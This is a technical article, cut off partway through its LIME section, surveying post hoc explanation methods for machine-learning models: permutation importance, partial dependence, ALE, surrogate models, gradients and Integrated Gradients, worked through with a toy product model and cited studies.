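# Post Hoc Explanations of Complex Models and Their Limits

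## What it means to explain a trained model

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model, produced after training by a procedure separate from the model. It can be a ranking of the inputs by importance, a curve, a small decision tree, or a list of scores for a single prediction. People want such accounts because many of the models that rate loan applicants, analyze medical scans or estimate the risk of reoffending are secret or too complicated to understand directly. Researchers disagree about how far these accounts can be relied on and whether it would be better to build models that don't need them.

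### The model as a function

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features and returns an output, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A *feature* is one input variable, for example an income, a pixel, or a word. Training determines $f$, and a post hoc explanation leaves it unchanged.

A lender's model might have 30 yes/no features, such as whether the applicant owns a home or has missed a payment in the past year. It assigns a score to each of the $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible inputs. A typical explanation of this model consists of 30 numbers, one per feature.

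Whether 30 numbers are far too few depends on how the features combine. Suppose that a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points for every applicant, and that each of the other features also has a fixed effect. The model is then an *additive model*, meaning that its output is a sum of functions that each use one feature or a small group of features. A starting value and 30 effects, 31 numbers in all, reproduce all of the billion scores exactly. Now suppose instead that a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points for most applicants but by only 5 for those with a guarantor. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Allowing one adjustment for every pair of features adds 435 numbers, and one for every triple adds another 4,060. If every combination can have its own adjustment, the description is as long as the list of inputs.

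Size and interactions can therefore turn a model into a *black-box model*, meaning one whose computation the user cannot see or cannot follow. Secrecy can do the same to a simple model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk widely used in US bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but according to Rudin, the documentation indicates that it would be an interpretable model if the company released it. Disclosure would do little to explain a neural network with millions of weights, because a person can have every weight and still not know why one applicant scored lower than another.

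Whether a model is "too complicated" also depends on the observer, as Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and the same model can be clear to its engineers but opaque to a doctor.

### From a function to a few numbers

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give a general form that covers most methods for explaining single predictions. An explanation algorithm is a map $F$ that takes the model $f$, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and perhaps one particular input $x$, and returns $k$ numbers:

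$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k.$$

For the loan model, $k$ is typically 30. The result is a *low-dimensional summary*, which uses far fewer numbers than a full description of the model's behaviour would. Bordt and colleagues compare it with the mean or median of an income distribution, which is useful but doesn't capture how skewed the incomes are. They also note that a model's error rate and fairness measures have the same mathematical form, so the form alone doesn't make something an explanation in any useful sense. Someone also has to show which human question people can answer with the numbers.

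The person making a summary also chooses which inputs it should cover. Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2019), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, pick a set of inputs and look for the simple function whose predictions on that set are closest to the complex model's. The summary is global if the set is the whole dataset and local if it is a restricted region. More generally, a *global explanation* describes the model over a whole population of inputs, while a *local explanation* describes a single prediction, often by describing the region around it. The simple function is a *surrogate model*, which is fitted to the complex model's predictions and interpreted in its place. It approximates the complex model's outputs, which can differ from the real outcomes. For a linear model of US crime data with 15 predictors, Woody and colleagues found that a summary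 with only six of them accounted for about 95% of the variation in the model's predictions. A surrogate for the loan model might not fit as closely, so an analyst would have to measure the fit.

The most common local explanation is a *feature attribution*, a list of scores meant to show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A contribution only makes sense relative to a *baseline*, which is a reference input or distribution of inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most additive methods divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features, where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input being explained, and $x'$ is a baseline input.

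The choice matters even for a very simple model. Take the additive version of the loan model, in which a missed payment always costs 20 points, and suppose that 10% of applicants have missed one. For an applicant who has, the score for this feature is

- −20 if the baseline is an applicant with a clean record,
- −18 if the baseline is the average applicant, since $-20 \times (1 - 0.1) = -18$,
- 0 if the baseline is another applicant who also missed a payment.

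All three are correct, but they are based on different comparisons, and a list of scores is close to meaningless without its baseline. Sarpong and Commey make the broader point that every attribution method depends on assumptions, so anyone who reports the scores should report the assumptions too.

An explanation can also sound sensible but be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly predicts what the model does when someone changes its inputs or parts. For example, an explanation of the loan model might attribute a 20-point drop in score to a missed payment for every applicant. We can test this by switching the missed-payment feature from yes to no for an applicant with a guarantor and running the model again. In the version with the interaction, the score rises by only 5 points, so the explanation is unfaithful for that applicant.

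### The model, the world and the person

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model. But people also use "explanation" to mean a description of the world the model was trained on, or a reason that an institution owes to someone affected by a decision. Much of the confusion in this field comes from presenting one kind of explanation as another.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how a description of a model can differ from a description of the world. They trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then applied two variants of one attribution method. The variant that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index a score of zero, which correctly describes the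 model, because the model never received that feature. The variant that keeps the correlations gave it some of the credit, because body mass index carries information about the features the model did receive.

Which variant is better depends on the question. On a dataset of real loans, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution score and then set the top ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the variant that breaks correlations, so a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change this bank's prediction should prefer it. They then took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The variant that keeps correlations recovered more of those 40. It better suits a biologist choosing genes for further tests,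 who doesn't care which of several correlated genes a particular model uses.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about the world from a model because many different models may fit the same data about equally well. The set of all such models is called the *Rashomon set*, after a 1950 Japanese film in which four incompatible versions of a murder account for the events equally well. If one good loan model relies on income and another relies on postcode, a perfectly faithful description of either model doesn't settle whether income or postcode drives default.

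The data a model receives may not include the true cause of what it predicts. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. If the model received only features such as age and blood pressure, an explanation algorithm could report age as the cause of a disease, even if nobody recorded the true cause. The algorithm can only describe the model's geometry, such as how far a case lies from the decision boundary or what change in a feature would flip the prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). They accept that single elements of such a model don't represent anything in the world, but argue that scientists can still learn about a phenomenon by analysing the model as a whole.

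A reason owed to a person must meet yet another standard, which is partly legal. The EU Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a data protection judgment, describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It suggested that the company could state how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, even though it is the most complete possible description of the model. A company that invokes trade secrets must still show the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

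### Transparency and post hoc interpretation

The standard classification of methods comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which separates *transparency* ("how does the model work?") from *post hoc interpretation* ("what else can the model tell me?").

Lipton splits transparency into three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a unique solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a linear model with thousands of features has a well-understood training procedure but is too large for a person to simulate. Decomposability can also be hard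 to judge. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Post hoc interpretation requires none of this. Lipton observes that it is the only kind of interpretability people can claim for themselves, since they may make a decision by one process and later explain it by quite another. It is attractive because the modeller gives up no predictive accuracy. But Lipton warns that someone who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

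A model is *interpretable by design* if its makers built it so that a person can read specified parts of its computation directly. The chapter *Methods Overview* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning distinguishes models that a person can read in full from models in which a person can read only some parts, or only the grounds for a single prediction. The fully readable models may include only very sparse regressions and very short trees.

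The border between the two approaches is not sharp. The −18 in the loan example comes directly from the model's own coefficient, but *Methods Overview* notes that the same arithmetic produces Shapley values, which most people would class as post hoc. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internals of neural networks, also fits the division badly, because it starts after training but investigates how the model works. Bordt and colleagues write that a post hoc method applies the same statistic to every model, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for whatever statistic gives insight into a particular model.

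### A short history

Expert systems of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a conclusion. Neural networks had no such rules, and in the 1990s researchers began to extract rules from trained networks. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN, for example, produced decision trees. In 2001 Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance along with the random forest, and Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots. Saliency maps for image classifiers followed in 2013. According to the *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook, the field grew explosively from around 2015, especially research on methods that work on any model. Two of these, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), became the best-known explanation methods.

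### Three positions

Some researchers think people should train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with separate tools. Others, of whom Rudin is the best known, think high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable by design. A third group thinks researchers should work out what the internal parts of the trained model compute.

They part on four questions:

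1. Can a low-dimensional summary determine what a complex model does?
2. Do explanations match the model when researchers test them in experiments?
3. Do explanations help the people who use them?
4. How much accuracy, if any, does a model lose by being interpretable by design?

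## Summaries of a whole model: importance scores, average curves and surrogate models

Most global explanations are either a score for each feature, a curve for each feature, or a simple model that stands in for the complex one. A very small model is enough to show how they work and how they can fail. It has two features, each of which is −1 or +1 with equal probability and independently of the other, and its output is their product:

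$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2.$$

The output is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. Neither feature has an effect of its own, so the output depends only on their interaction. Suppose also that the true outcome always equals $f$.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the amount by which a model's error grows when someone scrambles one feature. The analyst measures the model's average error on a dataset, shuffles the column for feature $j$ while leaving everything else in place, and runs the same model again without retraining it. The score is the increase in error:

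$$\mathrm{VI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Here $L$ is a measure of error, such as squared error, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its value of feature $j$ shuffled. The shuffle is random, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, recommends repeating it several times.

In the product model, the shuffled value of $x_1$ equals the original half the time, and the error stays at 0. Otherwise the shuffled value has the opposite sign, so the prediction is off by 2 and the squared error is 4. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to 2, which gives $x_1$ an importance score of 2. By symmetry, $x_2$ has the same score.

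These scores correctly show that the model needs both features, but not how it uses them. A perfect model with the output $x_1 + x_2$ would get the same two scores, because shuffling $x_1$ again moves the prediction by 2 half the time. More generally, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that if the model is perfect, the error is squared and the features are independent, a feature's score is exactly twice its *total index*, which is the variance that remains in the output, on average, with all the other features held fixed. The total index adds the feature's own effect and all of its interactions into a single number, so the score does not separate them.

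Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after scrambling by the original error instead of subtracting. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error. The ratio is undefined for the product model because its original error is 0. They also compute the lowest and highest ratio across the Rashomon set of about equally accurate models.

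### Average curves and individual curves

A partial dependence plot is a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature changes. The analyst sets feature $j$ to some value $x$ in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, x_{i,-j}),$$

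where $x_{i,-j}$ is everything in row $i$ except feature $j$. In the product model, setting $x_1 = +1$ gives a prediction of +1 for the rows with $x_2 = +1$ and −1 for the rest. The average is 0. It is also 0 at $x_1 = -1$, and the same goes for $x_2$, so both curves are flat at zero. Someone who saw only these plots would conclude that the model ignores its inputs.

One remedy is to plot the curves before averaging them, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They called these *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves. Each row $i$ has its own curve, $\mathrm{ICE}_{i,j}(x) = f(x, x_{i,-j})$, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For $x_1$ in the product model, each row's curve is a line with slope +1 if $x_2 = +1$ and slope −1 if $x_2 = -1$.

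Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on noisy data. They simulated 1,000 observations in which the slope for one feature was −5 or +5 depending on the sign of another, then fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell. They also trained a random forest on Boston house prices. The average curve for home age was again largely flat, but predicted prices rose with age in some districts and fell in others.

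Individual curves are less of a summary, though, because a thousand rows give a thousand curves per feature. Curves that cross also show that there is an interaction but not which other feature is involved. For the Boston model, Goldstein and colleagues had to colour the curves by the number of rooms to find that age tended to raise the predicted price of large homes and lower that of small ones. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, mention some later methods that take a middle ground, such as REPID and GADGET, which divide the data into regions where the individual curves are more alike and report an effect for each region. For the product model, dividing the data by the value of $x_2$ would give two regions, each with one line that is exactly right.

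### Surrogate models

In the general form that Woody and colleagues give for surrogates, the summary is the function in a simple class $\Gamma$ whose predictions on a set of inputs $\tilde X$ are closest to the model's:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma' \in \Gamma} \; d(f, \gamma', \tilde X) + q_\lambda(\gamma').$$

Here $d$ measures how far the two functions' predictions differ, and the last term is an optional penalty for complexity. To report how much the summary captures, they use

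$$R^2_\gamma = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left[f(\tilde x_i) - \gamma(\tilde x_i)\right]^2}{\sum_i \left[f(\tilde x_i) - \bar f\right]^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average prediction. A value of 1 means that the summary matches the model on every chosen input. A value of 0 means that it does no better than a constant.

If the surrogate for the product model must be a linear function $a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, the best choice is $a = b_1 = b_2 = 0$, because the product averages 0 and has no correlation with either feature. This surrogate predicts 0 everywhere, so its $R^2$ is 0. Replacing each feature's straight line with a curve doesn't help, because each feature takes only two values and a straight line can already fit any function of two values. Adding the single term $x_1x_2$ raises $R^2$ to 1.

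With real models, nobody knows in advance which term is missing, so Woody and colleagues search for it. They fit a simple summary, compute $R^2$, and fit a small decision tree to the differences $f - \gamma$. The features near the top of this tree are candidates for an interaction. They add that interaction to the summary and repeat the process. They tested this on simulated data with an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, a separate effect of $x_3$, and three irrelevant features. An additive summary of the fitted model captured 61% of the variation in its predictions. Allowing the $x_1$–$x_2$ interaction raised this to 96%, and this was the most helpful pair in 98.9% of repeated simulations.

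In an example with real data, a model of California house prices with five features, a linear summary captured 66% of the variation in the model's predictions and an additive one 76%. Adding an interaction between longitude and latitude raised this to 81%. A three-way interaction with income fitted better still, but Woody and colleagues thought the improvement too small to justify the loss of interpretability. The summary they recommend therefore leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Linear summaries usually fitted better when $\tilde X$ was restricted to a smaller area, but the one for Los Angeles County captured less of the variation than the one for Greater Los Angeles.

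A surrogate can also be a decision tree. A tree of depth two reproduces the product model exactly by splitting on $x_1$ and then, in both branches, on $x_2$. Standard tree-building algorithms could still have trouble finding it, because they choose one split at a time and neither variable looks useful for the first split. Splitting on either variable leaves equal numbers of +1s and −1s in each branch.

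TREPAN, the 1990s method for extracting trees from neural networks, builds its tree by running the network on new inputs. Craven and Shavlik describe the procedure in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*:

1. TREPAN replaces the label of each training example with the network's own prediction.
2. It picks the node of the tree where further growth could most improve agreement with the network. The criterion is the estimated share of inputs that reach the node, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
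3. It generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, drawing each feature at random from its own distribution in the training data, and labels them with the network. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split. An ordinary tree has fewer and fewer examples to work with as it gets deeper.
4. It finds the best split on a single feature and tries to extend it to an "*m*-of-*n*" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
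5. It makes a node a leaf once it is confident that the network puts nearly all inputs there in the same class. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

TREPAN could overcome the obstacle in the product model by using *m*-of-*n* tests. A test that requires both $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = +1$ isolates a group with a single output, even though neither condition is useful alone.

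On four datasets, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. For recognising protein-coding DNA, its trees had 10 internal nodes on average and were 91.4% accurate, while a conventional algorithm trained directly on the data produced trees with 155 nodes and slightly lower accuracy. TREPAN's small trees were therefore good classifiers on this task, but they gave a different answer from the network on about one test case in 13.

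If the complex model is a collection of trees, a surrogate can match it exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert any random forest or boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. But that tree may still be far too large to read.

### Correlated features

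Besides averaging away interactions, these methods can fail because they run the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so the only real inputs are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1). The product model outputs +1 on both. Shuffling $x_1$ creates mismatched pairs half the time, so the permutation importance is still 2. The partial dependence curve is still flat at 0, a value the model never outputs.

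A second model that always outputs +1 gives the same output as the product model on every real case. Yet its permutation scores are 0, and its partial dependence curves are flat at +1. These results differ from the product model's only because of inputs for which nobody has data.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give a more lifelike example, a model that includes both pregnancy and gender. Permuting pregnancy to score its importance would mean evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. To test the effect of such unrealistic combinations, they simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. With linear models, the ranking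 was correct. The misranking thus comes from combining correlated features with a flexible model, since a linear model of a linear relationship extrapolates well.

Their explanation for random forests is that a tree has to make a prediction even where it has no data. If two features rise and fall together, the training points lie along a diagonal. Shuffling one feature can move a row far off that diagonal, where the tree averages outcomes from training points that may lie near either end of it. The prediction can therefore differ greatly from the one for the original row, which makes the shuffled feature seem important even if it is irrelevant. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions become much more variable away from the data.

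The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, where the variance of the prices is about 84. Shuffling ZN, a zoning feature, increased the squared error by about 220, so ZN ranked as the most important feature. When they restricted the shuffling so that new values stayed compatible with the other features, its score fell to 0.72. A second method of restriction lowered the score only to 54, so the remedy also depends on how one models the correlations. Their random forest on the same data was much less affected. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test that can indicate when extrapolation may have inflated a score.

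The usual remedy is *conditional* permutation, which draws new values of a feature from those that are plausible given the other features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, this can't change $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0. Another remedy is to remove or scramble the feature and train a new model. When Hooker and Mentch did this with data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature went from seeming important to quite unimportant.

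Researchers disagree about whether a feature should get a lower importance score because it is correlated with another. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the two correlated features each have a weight of 1 however strong the correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the conditional importance of each drops from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. They treat the lower number as the ground truth, because most of the information in one feature is available from the other. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard this kind of drop as an error about as serious as extrapolation, because a unit change in the feature still moves the prediction by the same amount.

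As with the two attribution variants that Chen and colleagues compared, the better choice depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a test should care about the information only that test provides. Someone who expects the two features to stop being correlated in future should care about the effect of changing one of them.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that needs much less extrapolation. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot uses small changes to real rows. The analyst

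1. divides the range of feature $j$ into intervals with boundaries $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$,
2. takes the rows whose value lies in interval $k$ and runs the model on each of them twice, with feature $j$ moved to the top and then to the bottom of the interval,
3. averages the differences within each interval,
4. adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the one containing $x$.

In symbols,

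$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k_j(x)} \frac{1}{n_j(k)} \sum_{i:\, x_{ij} \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big],$$

where $n_j(k)$ is the number of rows in interval $k$ and $k_j(x)$ is the interval containing $x$. A final step shifts the curve so that it averages zero.

ALE needs to average differences between predictions. Averaging the predictions themselves over rows with similar values of $x_1$ would also avoid extrapolation, but it would mix up the effects of correlated features. Apley's example is the function $x_1 + x_2^2$ with $x_2$ close to $x_1$. The average prediction near a given $x_1$ includes the contribution of $x_2^2$, whereas $x_2^2$ cancels in a difference between two predictions for the same row. Apley fitted a 100-leaf tree to 200 points from this function. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, while the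 partial dependence curves were badly off because they relied on the tree's predictions in corners without data. Partial dependence also needs 25 times as many runs of the model as ALE when both use 50 intervals.

But ALE still averages, so interactions can still cancel. In the original product model, the only possible interval runs from −1 to +1, and the difference across it is $2x_2$. This is +2 for half the rows and −2 for the other half, so the ALE curve is flat at zero, like the partial dependence curve. Because the features have only two values, ALE also can't take a small step between −1 and +1. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, it therefore has to use the same impossible inputs as the other methods.

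If the features of the product model are instead normally distributed with a correlation of $\rho$, the two curves differ. Partial dependence stays at zero. The local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among rows near a given $x_1$, so the accumulated effect is a parabola, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. (Apley's 2016 manuscript omits the factor of one half, which follows from the definition.) Apley doesn't claim that the parabola is a better description than the flat line, and doubts that single-feature effects mean much when the interaction is this strong. A second-order ALE plot is a better option. It covers a pair of features together and recovers the product, apart from terms that depend on one feature alone.

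ALE also needs plenty of data because each average uses only the rows in one interval. In simulations, Heiß and colleagues found it particularly sensitive to sample size. For both ALE and partial dependence, using training data instead of held-out data added negligible bias, which usually mattered less than having a larger sample.

### What to average away

The methods disagree about the product model because they average different things:

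| Method | What it averages | Result for $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Errors after shuffling a feature | 2 for each feature |
| Partial dependence | Predictions, over all values of the other features | Flat at 0 |
| Individual curves | Nothing | Slopes of +1 and −1 |
| Accumulated local effects | Changes in prediction, among rows with similar values of the feature | Flat at 0 |
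| Linear surrogate | Everything except straight-line effects | $R^2 = 0$ |
| Depth-two tree | Nothing, for this model | Exact |

Permutation importance detects the interaction because it squares the changes before averaging them, so a rise in one row can't cancel a fall in another. Squaring also removes the direction of the changes. Partial dependence and ALE keep the direction, but opposite effects can cancel when averaged. Zhu and Apley therefore want two importance measures for each feature, one for its average effect and one for its total effect, including interactions. A large gap between the two reveals a strong interaction. Their measure of the total effect accumulates local effects along many separate paths before averaging them.

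The analyst also has to choose which correlations to preserve. *xplainfi* describes a *relative* importance score, computed by shuffling a feature while preserving its relationship with a chosen set of other features. An empty set gives ordinary permutation importance, and a set containing all the other features gives the conditional version. For a loan model, shuffling postcodes among applicants with similar incomes would measure how much the model relies on postcode beyond what income reveals.

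## Explanations of single predictions: gradients, LIME, Shapley values, rules and counterfactuals

A local explanation covers one prediction, so opposite effects on different people can't cancel out as they do in a partial dependence curve. But most local methods reduce the model's behaviour around an input to one score per feature, which can also hide interactions.

Suppose that the features of the product model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ can now take any value, are independent, and average zero. The model outputs 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output at (1, 1) and lowers it at (−1, −1). Only some methods give different explanations at these two points.

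In their taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey compare methods by the mathematical properties they satisfy. One of these is *completeness*, which means that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')].$$

If the baseline is a single input $x'$, the last term is $f(x')$. Another property is *linearity*. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, a linear method gives it the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, a random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so a linear method can explain the forest by averaging the explanations of its trees.

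### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which gives each feature the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

For an image classifier, $f$ is the score of one class and the features are pixels, so people usually display the gradient as a heat map. For the product model, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which equals (1, 1) at the input (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the input (−1, −1), so it correctly distinguishes the two points.

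However, many heat maps show only absolute values, which makes the two explanations identical. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, and suggests that the sign of a pixel's gradient depends on the context. A white ball on a dark background would have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, even if the classifier recognises both.

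Gradients satisfy linearity but not completeness, because the slope at one point doesn't determine how far the output is from its baseline value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$, a problem called *saturation*.

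Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by amounts too small for a person to see and tracked the gradient for a single pixel. The network kept classifying the image correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

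The user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples $n$, and the choice of $\sigma$ can matter a lot. For the function that levels off at 1, the expected score at $x = 2$ is the share of noisy inputs that fall below 1, which is 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.16 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.31 for $\sigma = 2$. More noise helps with saturation, but the result describes a wider region.

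Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knew the correct map, but a map that looks cleaner isn't necessarily more faithful. The average does at least have a clear mathematical interpretation if the gradients keep their signs. Sarpong and Commey show that it is then the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, which isn't true of averaged absolute values.

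### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, deals with saturation by using gradients from the whole way between a baseline and the input. The user

1. chooses a baseline input $x'$,
2. moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and computes the gradient at many points along it,
3. averages these gradients and multiplies the average for each feature by the total change in that feature.

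As a formula,

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

For the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the rest. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in output. In general, the gradients times the changes in the features add up to the change in output on each small step, so over the whole line they add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method is therefore complete, and it is also linear.

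Completeness lets people add up scores for groups of features. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score, while unbonded pairs contributed −3%.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate it to within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which Sarpong and Commey use to illustrate saturation, shows why this check is useful. It rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend gives 0.87 with 20 steps and 0.97 with 100.

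The baseline usually matters more. Sarpong and Commey calculate the scores for the product model at (1, 1). Each feature gets 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0), but the scores are 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. The scores at (−1, −1) with a baseline of (0, 0) are also 0.5 each, so Integrated Gradients, unlike the plain gradient, doesn't distinguish the two points.

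For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline, because it contains no objects and the model typically gives it a score near zero. But any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly 0, since $x_j - x'_j = 0$. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball's pixels get no credit. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image.

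The straight-line path is also a choice. As *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete scores, but they may give different scores to features that play identical roles. In the product model, if we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing $x_1$ first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to change, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to $x_1$.

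The path from the baseline to the input doesn't even have to be direct. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers the product of two features with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), so the output is 0 at both points. The straight line gives both features a score of 0. A path that goes through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives them 1 and −1, which also add up to 0. Completeness constrains only the total, so it can't rule out the second pair of scores, strange as they are.

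Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. But *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that an average over several paths can also have this property, so symmetry alone doesn't uniquely determine Integrated Gradients.

Some other methods for neural networks, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the output back through the network layer by layer using fixed rules. They also satisfy completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute exactly the same function and showed that these methods gave them different scores. Integrated Gradients would give both networks the same scores because it depends only on the function.

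### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a linear surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. It doesn't need gradients, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Represent it as a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present and 0 that it is absent.
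2. Create many altered versions by switching off random parts, and run the model on each version $z$.
3. Give each version a weight that depends on its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Select at most $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model $g$ to those parts by minimising the weighted error

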